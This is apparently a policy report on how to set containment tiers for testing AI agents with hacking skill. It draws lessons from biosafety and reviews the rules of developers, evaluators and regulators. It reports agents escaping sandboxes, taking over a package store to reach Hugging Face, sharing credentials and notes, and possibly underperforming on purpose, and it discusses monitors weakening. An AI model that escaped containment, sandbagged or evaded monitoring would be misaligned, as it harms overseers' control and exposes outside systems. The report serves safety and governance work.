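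The Beijing and CDC cases matter most for a cyber ladder. Nothing leaked from the high-level laboratory. People carried the organism out because they had wrongly concluded that it no longer needed that level of containment. An operator makes the same mistake if it moves an agent to a weaker sandbox after a test that underestimated its skill, and strengthening the top tier would not prevent this. Any move to a lower tier therefore needs its own check. Biologists now run a separate test to confirm that nothing in a sample still grows before they release it. The corresponding test for an agent would be harder, since the agent might deliberately underperform.

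This record cannot show how much each level reduces risk, because investigators write about escapes that somebody noticed, and there is no public total of the hours worked at each level without an accident. Higher levels also hold more dangerous organisms, so comparing their accidents with those at lower levels would be misleading even with good figures. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that tiers protect against the routes their designers considered, provided somebody maintains the barriers, but protect poorly against shared services and wrong labels.

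### A pathogen does not look for a way out

The largest difference between the two fields is that an AI agent, unlike a virus, can look for ways around its containment. The virus at Pirbright reached the soil because a pipe leaked, whereas an agent that meets a block may spend hours searching for another route. Biologists can test a barrier against heat, pressure and wear and expect the result to last. A barrier for agents has to be tested against an attacker, and the result stops being reliable once a more capable attacker exists.

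Pathogens are also better understood than AI agents. Doctors have decades of records on how tuberculosis spreads, and a laboratory can assume that next year's sample will behave much as this year's does. A new model may acquire skills during training that its developer has not yet measured, and new tools or a larger token budget can add more after release, so an agent's risk group would need an expiry date.

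Agents are in some ways easier to contain than pathogens. A sandbox often holds only an agent's tools while its model runs elsewhere, so an operator can stop an escaped agent by stopping the model, unless the agent has installed software outside the sandbox that can continue without it. Biologists have no equivalent way to stop an escaped virus. Operators can also record everything an agent does, replay the run and test a repaired sandbox against the same attack, whereas biologists investigating an escape have to reconstruct it from soil samples and memory.

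Biosafety's institutions transfer to AI better than its levels do, because they don't depend on whether the organism being contained is intelligent. In the United States, laboratories that hold certain especially dangerous organisms must register with the government, accept inspections, and report any theft, loss or release. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009) is an advisory manual, but it acknowledges that laws have made compliance compulsory in some circumstances. An AI regulator could likewise license sites for the most dangerous hacking tests and inspect them before the first run.

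However, licensing did not prevent the Pirbright release. The government department that licensed and inspected the site was also an important customer of its laboratories. A review after the outbreak recommended moving inspection to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no such interest. An inspector of AI test sites would need the same independence and have to check package stores, monitoring links and partners' machines as well as the sandbox.

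Incident reporting may be the easiest part to copy. The sixth edition of the US manual stresses thorough procedures for reporting accidents and exposures, according to Tradeline's *Latest BMBL Edition Offers Enhanced Guidelines for Biosafety Facilities* (2022). Reports are most useful when they include near misses. If OpenAI had told other developers in May that its agents were leaving notes for one another in a package store, AISI might have looked for similar behaviour before its July tests. Companies have reasons to keep such events quiet, including embarrassment and the risk of helping attackers, so a reporting scheme would probably need a legal duty and a confidential channel.

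### What became of AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modeled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered systems that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic placed its own models of the time there. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed limited ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined, and promised to pause training or release if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

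At first an ASL label could describe both the dangerous model and the precautions for it, which invited much the same confusion that WHO had described among readers of its biosafety manual. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, calling the abilities that would trigger action "capability thresholds" and keeping "ASL" for the sets of safeguards. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Hacking skill had no formal threshold in that policy, so the levels did not specify how to contain an agent that could attack its own sandbox.

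The promise to pause lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy to say it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A biologist without a BSL-4 laboratory cannot lawfully work with Ebola, even if a rival has started. Anthropic could change its rule because it had written the rule itself and no outside body licensed its work.

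The table compares what the three ladders would contribute to one for hacking agents.

| Template | Trigger | Requirement | Verification | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | The strongest class of attacker the company wants to stop | A set of measures for each level, with two, four and then eight independent layers | Testers attack each layer separately and, from SL4, try to get weights out from inside | Skilled agents start inside and work in groups, and short commands pass under limits on bulk data |
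| Biosafety levels | The organism together with the procedure | Practices, equipment and building, all at the same level | Licences, inspections and accident reports where the law demands them | Shared services, and organisms that staff wrongly believe to be harmless |
| Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (2023) | Dangerous abilities that the developer finds in its model | Safeguards in place before training or release continues | Mostly the developer's own tests | The developer can rewrite the rule |

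## Rating an agent's skill before it is safe to test

Unlike a biologist, who usually knows which organism is in a sample before choosing a laboratory, a developer doesn't know how well a new model can hack until somebody tests it. Testers run the model without its safeguards, and they have to choose a sandbox before they start. If the containment tier depends on measured skill, the developer can't choose a tier without first running the tests that the tier is meant to make safe.

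Guessing a model's skill is dangerous only if the model turns out to be more skilled than expected, which is the result testers most need to know about. A weak sandbox can also spoil the measurement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for solutions to their test, and any task completed with a stolen solution would have inflated their scores.

Testing an agent with its safeguards on would be less dangerous but would mismeasure its skill, because refusals would count as failures. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A skill test with safeguards on could therefore rank Astra below Sol, although Astra is more skilled at hacking.

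### One agent, several ratings

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. A containment rule could use the time horizon directly, for example by requiring a virtual machine above one hour and a sealed site above eight hours.

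Such a rule could assign the same model to two tiers. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite in May took 12 hours. But models solved about 8% of the suite's tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, so testing with a small budget clearly misses some skill. If a model's score is still rising when it runs out of tokens, the score is only a lower bound.

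AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Finding an unknown flaw in a hypervisor might take a specialist months, so a test capped at 100 million tokens could not rule out that an agent can do it.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money here. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens. At the speed and price of that run, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300 and take almost nine days. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI had a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. A billion-token run would not fit in those four days unless several copies could share the work.

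An agent's rating also depends on the system around the model. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues for assessing that whole system, including the harness, the tools and the degree of autonomy. Marchand and colleagues used a simple harness for SandboxEscapeBench and say that memory or planning tools might raise the scores. They also gave each agent its own virtual machine, so their scores are for agents working alone. Agents can also work together, as OpenAI's did in July when they shared credentials and discoveries, and an operator cannot infer a group's skill from one member's score.

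A newer model may also score lower than its predecessor on some tasks. AISI found this on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a better overall score doesn't show that a model has improved at escaping sandboxes. Checkpoints (copies of a model saved during development) can differ too. A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier one, and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a second AISI range. A rating should therefore apply to a single checkpoint rather than to every version sold under the same name.

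Refusals are easy to miss if testers check only a model's first reply. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of SandboxEscapeBench's 18 tasks at the start, but Marchand and colleagues found later language resembling a refusal in about 46% of its runs. Some models still solved the task after such a refusal, so testers have to read the whole run to know whether a failure shows a lack of skill. A model might also underperform on purpose, and OpenAI has admitted that it would probably not catch Astra doing so.

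Cheating can raise a score, but most of these problems lower it. A containment rule should therefore use the highest credible score, not an average, and treat it as a minimum estimate of the agent's skill.

### Skill that appears during training

Developers often do their formal tests shortly before release, but agents run commands throughout much of their training. In May, an agent in an OpenAI training run tried to make the package store fetch files for it, weeks before the cyber test that led to the Hugging Face incident. If developers assign a tier only after the formal test, they have to choose the training sandbox without a rating of the model's skill.

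Checking a model repeatedly during training requires a test that uses little compute. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. However, the researchers found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could solve. A developer could raise the containment tier if a checkpoint improves on the smaller test, but a disappointing result would not justify keeping the tier unchanged.

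### When every model passes

Suppose an agent belongs in tier 3 if it can escape a badly configured container but cannot find new flaws in a virtual machine. Escaping the container shows that it needs at least tier 3, but only failure against the virtual machine can show that it does not need tier 4. When models start to pass the hardest available test, the test is saturated. Testers can still use it to move an agent up, but no longer have a result that justifies stopping at a particular tier.

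This has already happened to several tests. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's suite on every attempt, even with only 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs, which gives 95% confidence that its success rate on that network is at least 78%. The result doesn't show how it would do on a harder network, and AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

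A saturated test can still show differences in speed. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, more than twice the time and money its successor needed. Speed matters because staff must stop an agent before it gets through the next barrier. But an agent that moves quickly through a company network may be slow to get past a hypervisor.

Among the newest results, FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of 226 real-world challenges, is the most informative published measure of zero-day discovery. The challenges have no planted flaws or prescribed route. Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, which tests complete multi-stage attacks, and a suite of smaller Atomic Challenges.

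| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges on real systems, so a developer who looked only at the Atomic suite might wrongly conclude that it could not get any better at finding flaws. The evasion tests can still measure improvement, and the flat result there is encouraging for people who rely on monitoring.

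FrontierCyber has limits as a basis for tiers. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are imperfect. The scores don't count zero-days alone, because models can solve some challenges with known flaws. The Elite result is the best evidence that Astra might not need the strictest containment, but Irregular doesn't state how many Elite challenges there were. If Astra failed all of 20, a success rate of up to 14% would still be plausible. The assessment also doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November.

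### Lead time

A secure test site can take so long to build that the agents it was designed for are out of date when it opens. If the length of task that agents can manage doubles every D months, then over L months of construction it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a site took 12 months to build, agents would be able to complete tasks about 5.9 times as long (2^(12/4.7)) when it opened as when construction began. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

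The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another estimate of rapid growth. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten professional security experts and found that AI offensive cyber capability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded AISI's trend. In May, AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI later found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. It did not convert this into a doubling time, but dividing its February estimate of 4.7 months by 1.6 gives about 2.9 months.

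| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth during a 12-month build |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| February estimate adjusted for a 50-million-token budget | about 2.9 months | about 17 times |

The last row is rough and may be too low, because the two newer models had already beaten the February trend at the smaller budget. None of these estimates includes the Astra models, and after testing those models, AISI said there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

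Designing a site for agents more skilled than today's may keep it useful for only a few months, or not at all. Suppose a builder plans for agents that can manage tasks ten times as long, and the build takes 12 months. If the length of task that agents can manage doubles every 4.7 months, they reach that level in 15.6 months, which leaves less than four months of use. If it doubles every 2.9 months, they pass that level before the site opens.

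This calculation uses task length as a measure of how strong containment has to be, but nobody has shown that it is one. An agent that can do tasks ten times as long doesn't find it ten times easier to cross an air gap. Lead time is therefore a better argument against relying on software barriers than against relying on physical separation. A builder could start with the parts that take longest and depend least on the agent's skill, such as the building and a separate network, and choose the software shortly before the site opens.

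More organisations will soon need such sites. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects models with downloadable weights to reach the Astra models' level during 2027. A university that starts a 12-month build now may want to study one of those models when the site opens.

### Starting at the strictest tier

A developer could put every new model in the strictest available environment and relax containment as evidence accumulates. This doesn't require forecasting the model's skill, and it fails only if the strictest environment is too weak.

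AISI's Zero Energy tests show how containment can limit the harm from a setup mistake. A misconfigured router gave the models extra access. AISI's review had missed the error, and the NCSC's design review had found no complete route to the target. But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that all the tests ran with the internet off, and AISI monitored the models separately. The mistake made the result harder to interpret but did not expose anyone else's computers. A similar mistake in Anthropic's test environments led to attacks on real companies.

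The drawback is limited testing capacity. Suppose a sealed site can hold two models at a time for two weeks each, or 52 a year. A developer with five training projects, each producing one checkpoint a week, could test only a fifth of its 260 checkpoints a year, and every project would still need somewhere safe to run in the meantime. Relaxing containment also requires a capability test that the model fails, so if models pass all the available tests, many could be left waiting at the top tier. Staff would then have a strong incentive to accept weak evidence.

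In June 2026, this approach would have kept OpenAI's research model away from any package store with an internet connection. The agents might still have taken over the store, but they could not have used it to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI did not move frontier training offline until the autumn, so this approach would probably have delayed the model by months.

### Forecasting and adding a margin

A developer could instead start from the last model it rated, estimate how much skill has grown since, and add a margin for error. If the last model had a horizon of 14 hours and its successor arrives three months later, a doubling time of 4.7 months gives an expected horizon of about 22 hours. A threefold margin raises that to 65 hours, and the developer chooses containment for an agent at that level.

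Past forecasts suggest the margin has to be large. A planner who used AISI's November 2025 estimate would have expected growth of 2.8 times in a year. A twofold margin would have fallen just short of the February estimate, and the adjusted estimate would have required about sixfold. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year and progress still outpaced them.

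A developer that allows a large safety margin may build containment it turns out not to need. But before the model exists, only a forecast can help the developer decide what containment to build.

In June, OpenAI could have started its forecast from GPT-5.5. That model solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The suite could not have measured any further gains in GPT-5.5's successors, so a cautious rule would have required the top tier.

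A less cautious rule might have moved the agents from containers to virtual machines and left the package store in place. The forecast would also have left out the effect of training the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, because the trend behind it was based on agents working alone.

### Testing in stages

In staged testing, a developer starts with an easy test and strengthens containment before each harder one. The first stage might use one agent, a small token budget, known flaws and no network. Later stages would add tokens, tools and other agents. Before each stage, containment must be strong enough to hold the agent even if it performs as well as it plausibly could. If the agent does something the testers did not expect, they stop and find out how it did it.

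SandboxEscapeBench used part of this approach. During development, models found four escape routes that Marchand and colleagues had not intended, including default login details left in the virtual machine. The agents were still inside that machine, so the researchers could close the routes without an incident outside it. Testers can also use models they have already rated to search the next environment for weaknesses. In July, AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform.

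Testing in five three-day stages, with two days of review after each, would take 25 days, far longer than the few days AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Early results can also be misleading, because a model may gain an ability suddenly when its budget rises, or hold back while the test is easy. Developers should therefore strengthen containment on schedule, even if the model performs poorly in the early stages.

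OpenAI would have had to apply the stages to training as well as to formal tests. By 26 May, its agents had used a flaw in the package store to reach the internet. Under a staged rule, that would have counted as a test result, and OpenAI would have had to strengthen the environment before agents could continue working in it. The rule would have applied again on 27 June, when on-call staff traced scanning to the ExploitGym run and let the run continue. If somebody had recognised the scanning as a containment failure, the rule would not have allowed staff to make that choice.

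Developers can combine these approaches. They can use a forecast to guide construction a year ahead, hold new models in the strictest available tier until testers know more, and use stages to gather the evidence for relaxing it. In June, that combination would probably have led OpenAI to wait for an offline environment. The delay would have set OpenAI back considerably, but it lost time anyway when it paused research and training after the escapes.

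## What developers, evaluators and governments now require

OpenAI bases some of a model's containment requirements on the model's hacking skill, mostly under rules it wrote after July 2026. Evaluators and governments usually base theirs on other factors, such as how freely an agent acts, what it is used for, or how much computing power went into training it.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has two thresholds for hacking skill. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

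- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

OpenAI will not release a model it rates High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For one it rates Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release it.

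These rules left a gap in July. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach, as High rather than Critical, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). An agent could therefore be skilled enough to escape OpenAI's test environment without triggering the framework's requirement for safeguards during development. A threshold for containment would have to be lower than Critical, which refers to many hardened systems, because an agent only has to escape the one sandbox it is in.

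### The pause in August

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. The next day it announced that it was pausing all internal work with the model until that work met stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and more monitoring.

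As part of a wider slowdown, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

Under the rules that OpenAI described on 18 August, either a model's skill or the type of work can trigger the strictest safeguards. These safeguards apply to all work with Astra or specialised cyber models, and to cyber-related work with any other model. OpenAI also requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and for software that a model's output might compromise. For example, a program that grades an agent's answers could need its own sandbox, because the agent might hide an attack in an answer.

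Monitoring requirements also depended on a model's cyber capability. Models at Sol's level or above required monitoring during all reinforcement learning and during evaluations with tools, while Astra required monitoring whenever it used tools.

OpenAI tightened Astra's containment when it only suspected that the model would be rated Critical. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days after announcing the pause. Some of the evidence came from a test against a hardened browser, in which Astra combined several flaws, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host. Astra also scored 100% on a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While attempting that test, Astra discovered and used two zero-days. A company that waited for results like these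 before strengthening its sandboxes would have to run the most dangerous tests in weaker sandboxes.

In its August announcement, OpenAI did not specify how its strictest level differed from the one below, so an outsider couldn't use the announcement to check whether a particular sandbox qualified.

### Safety cases before training

AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. In September OpenAI proposed that safety cases, including the case for containment, should come before frontier training runs. Staff would then have to justify starting a run, instead of needing a reason to stop one as they do under a threshold.

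For example, a developer might claim that no single failure could give agents in a training run internet access. It would then have to list every service the agents could reach and show what would happen if they took over each one. An honest attempt in June would have identified OpenAI's package store.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It relies on sandboxing and monitoring most heavily during research, because it has the least evidence of a model's alignment then. It also uses its strongest models to continuously red-team its research environment. Failed attacks can serve as evidence in a safety case, but only about attackers no more skilled than those models.

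By then, OpenAI's rules depended less on a model's skill than they had in August. OpenAI now trains all its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Applying the same rule to all frontier models slows some work unnecessarily, but nobody has to rate a model before choosing its sandbox. The framework may also change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it.

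### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has centred on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe the company's planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Neither sets containment tiers, in which a given level of skill automatically requires a given sandbox.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy came closer to requiring a safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a commitment to make "an affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. But Anthropic tied that commitment to a model's ability to do AI research, not to its hacking skill.

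Anthropic changed its containment after its own incidents. Clubic reported that the company had cut internet access from all its internal evaluations, which is stricter than a skill threshold because it also covers weak models. Anthropic has also agreed to let outside experts work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that these "embedded evaluators" would have roughly an employee's access, so they could watch training and question staff. They could presumably also check a sandbox before a run and investigate afterwards.

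Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, includes a threshold for models that would substantially help with serious cyberattacks. The company recommends security at roughly RAND's SL2 for such models and sends its response plans to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. However, SL2 is meant to protect weights from theft by outsiders, so the recommendation offers little guidance on containing an agent that already runs code inside the company.

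Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, has a similar weakness. One of its danger scenarios is an AI that can take over a well-protected corporate network without human help. If Meta concluded that a model would uniquely enable such an attack and that it could not reduce the risk, it would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. It would also protect the model against hacking and theft, as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. These measures mainly restrict access to the model rather than limiting which systems the model can reach.

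### The evaluators' new rules

AISI promised three changes before it resumed its highest-risk cyber tests: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring of evaluations, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had made all three, with support from the NCSC. The real-time monitoring addresses a failure in July, when nobody was watching the runs.

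Testers may prevent many escape attempts by removing impossible tasks and stating clearly which systems are in scope. Impossible tasks and unclear scope both contributed to the 2026 incidents, so fixing them could matter as much as a better sandbox.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which AISI published on 12 October 2026, says the institute wants to help develop practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but does not seek "to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It also says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, which is when containment is most likely to matter and when outside testers usually have no access.

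The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Securing AI testing environments*, dated 12 November 2026, applies when agents have access to code execution, tools, credentials or networks, and when testers have reduced or removed a model's safeguards. It tells operators to work out how an agent might misuse its access, issue short-lived credentials that they can quickly cancel, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. A rehearsal might have helped OpenAI in September, when the automatic stop failed and staff took about two and a half hours to end the run by hand.

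The Australian guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests, and it gives them a reason to ask about containment before approving one. Whether it applies depends on how the test is set up, so an organisation can use it without knowing how skilled the agent is. The drawback is that the same guidance covers beginner-level and expert-level agents.

### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum for isolation, which is one of the clearest official statements on the subject. A container alone falls short of that minimum, whatever the agent's skill. But the minimum is too low for agents as skilled as the one in the Trail of Bits trial, which escaped an ordinary virtual machine that would have met it.

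In August the NCSC published broader interim advice on AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency recommends blocking network connections by default and keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model separate where possible. Operators should also be able to halt an agent immediately. For especially risky work, the NCSC considers the most robust approach to be a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

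The NCSC bases the strength of these controls mainly on autonomy, so an agent that only makes suggestions to a person needs less containment than one that acts alone. This is sensible for an ordinary business, which can tell whether a person approves an agent's actions but can't measure the agent's hacking skill. It works less well for testers, because two fully autonomous agents can differ greatly in what they can break into.

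The advice also includes four levels of network access, which Heaton (2026) summarises for businesses in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. The last column compares these levels with cases from 2026.

| Level | What the agent can reach | How agents got out at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | AISI's agents used access they had permission to use; Anthropic's used access that nobody knew about |
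| 2 | Approved destinations only | OpenAI's agents took over an approved package store |
| 3 | Only the service that runs the model | In the test CoSAI described, some models used that connection to reach the internet |
| 4 | Nothing outside, with the model running inside the sandbox | No known case |

The failures at levels 2 and 3 suggest that a highly skilled agent can escape through a single permitted connection. Level 4 is difficult to use with frontier models because they need expensive hardware and the developer has to place its valuable weights at the test site. An outside tester such as AISI would also need to get the weights from the developer or run the test at the developer's site.

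The NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance. After the Zero Energy results, it told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Help Net Security reported in December. This ties its advice to agents' growing cyber skill, but leaves each organisation to decide how much to strengthen its containment.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity. Whether a model is covered depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks. Its security measures include sandboxes, such as virtual machines, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to outside systems, but it doesn't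 specify stronger isolation for more skilled agents. It also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what this means in practice.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also uses computing power to determine which developers it covers. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The law lets each developer choose the safeguards it describes.

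OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies both laws. It covers models OpenAI has released, but covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It might well cover an agent that breaks out of a research sandbox, but might not cover routine training without an escape. OpenAI (2026) also acknowledges that some of its internal practices exceed current legal requirements. OpenAI could probably reverse some of the containment measures it adopted in the autumn without breaking either law, although a regulator might object if the change made OpenAI's statements about its safeguards untrue.

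At the end of September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. Britain's Prime Minister committed the country in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. The government also plans procedures for responding to incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain the incidents and support the people affected, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. These procedures would help after an escape, which a containment tier is meant to prevent.

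Cybersecurity agencies have coordinated more closely than legislators. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives general advice on anticipating what could go wrong with agents. The same agencies could agree on minimum isolation for each level of offensive cyber capability, so that developers wouldn't have to follow five different sets of advice.

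### Existing requirements side by side

The table combines binding rules, company policies and advice. An empty cell means that no public requirement is known.

| Source of the requirement | Skill band | Isolation demanded | Monitoring demanded | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, frontier training | All frontier models | Sandboxes, virtual machines and no live internet | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools | OpenAI's safety advisers and a board committee |
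| OpenAI's August rules | GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's August rules | Critical, suspected or confirmed | Strictest level | All use with tools | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, internal evaluations | All models | No internet access | | Embedded evaluators, once they start |
| AISI, its own cyber tests | | Virtual machines and tighter internet controls | Real-time | AISI, with NCSC support |
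| NCSC advice | | A hypervisor at least; disconnection for the riskiest work | Real-time for higher-risk work | The operator |
| Australian testing guidance | | A secure, controlled test environment | Monitoring and human oversight | The operator's senior leaders |
| EU AI Act and Code | | Adequate cybersecurity; sandboxes among the Code's measures | | European Commission |
| California's Act | | | | State authorities |
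| White House accord | | | | External auditors |

The second column has no entry for AISI's apprentice or practitioner levels. OpenAI's bands refer to its own models and thresholds, so a university that wants to test a model with downloadable weights cannot look up which sandbox it needs. AISI could help by publishing the band of each such model it tests, but someone would still have to decide what isolation that band requires.

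The isolation column is hard to fill because engineers have no accepted way to grade a sandbox. Rob Whiteley's TechRadar article reviews the obvious candidates. OWASP, a software security group, offers checklists. The US standards agency NIST covers risk management across an organisation, and the research organisation MITRE catalogues attack techniques. The Cloud Security Alliance grades agents by autonomy in four stages, from "Intern" to "Principal". None of these measures how well a sandbox would hold against a skilled agent. Whiteley sells sandboxes and favours a different scheme, but his description of the gap fits the table above, where most entries describe a type of technology or just call for good security.

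Several of the monitoring requirements don't specify how many escapes a monitor must detect or how quickly staff must stop them, so an operator could meet them with a monitor that catches very little. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for deciding whether a serious alert is false is a partial exception. Detection may also be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A requirement could set a minimum detection rate in staged escapes and make developers strengthen isolation if the rate for a new model fell below it.

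The last column depends heavily on the goodwill of the companies being checked. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture's head of cybersecurity has publicly called for air gaps, so the firm may be willing to recommend expensive measures, but Anthropic would be free to ignore them. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit organisations, which would use their own funding.

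AISI has more independence but less certain access to models. It receives them before release under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. In September, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in October that AISI was testing the latest models and that he was confident it could continue. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".
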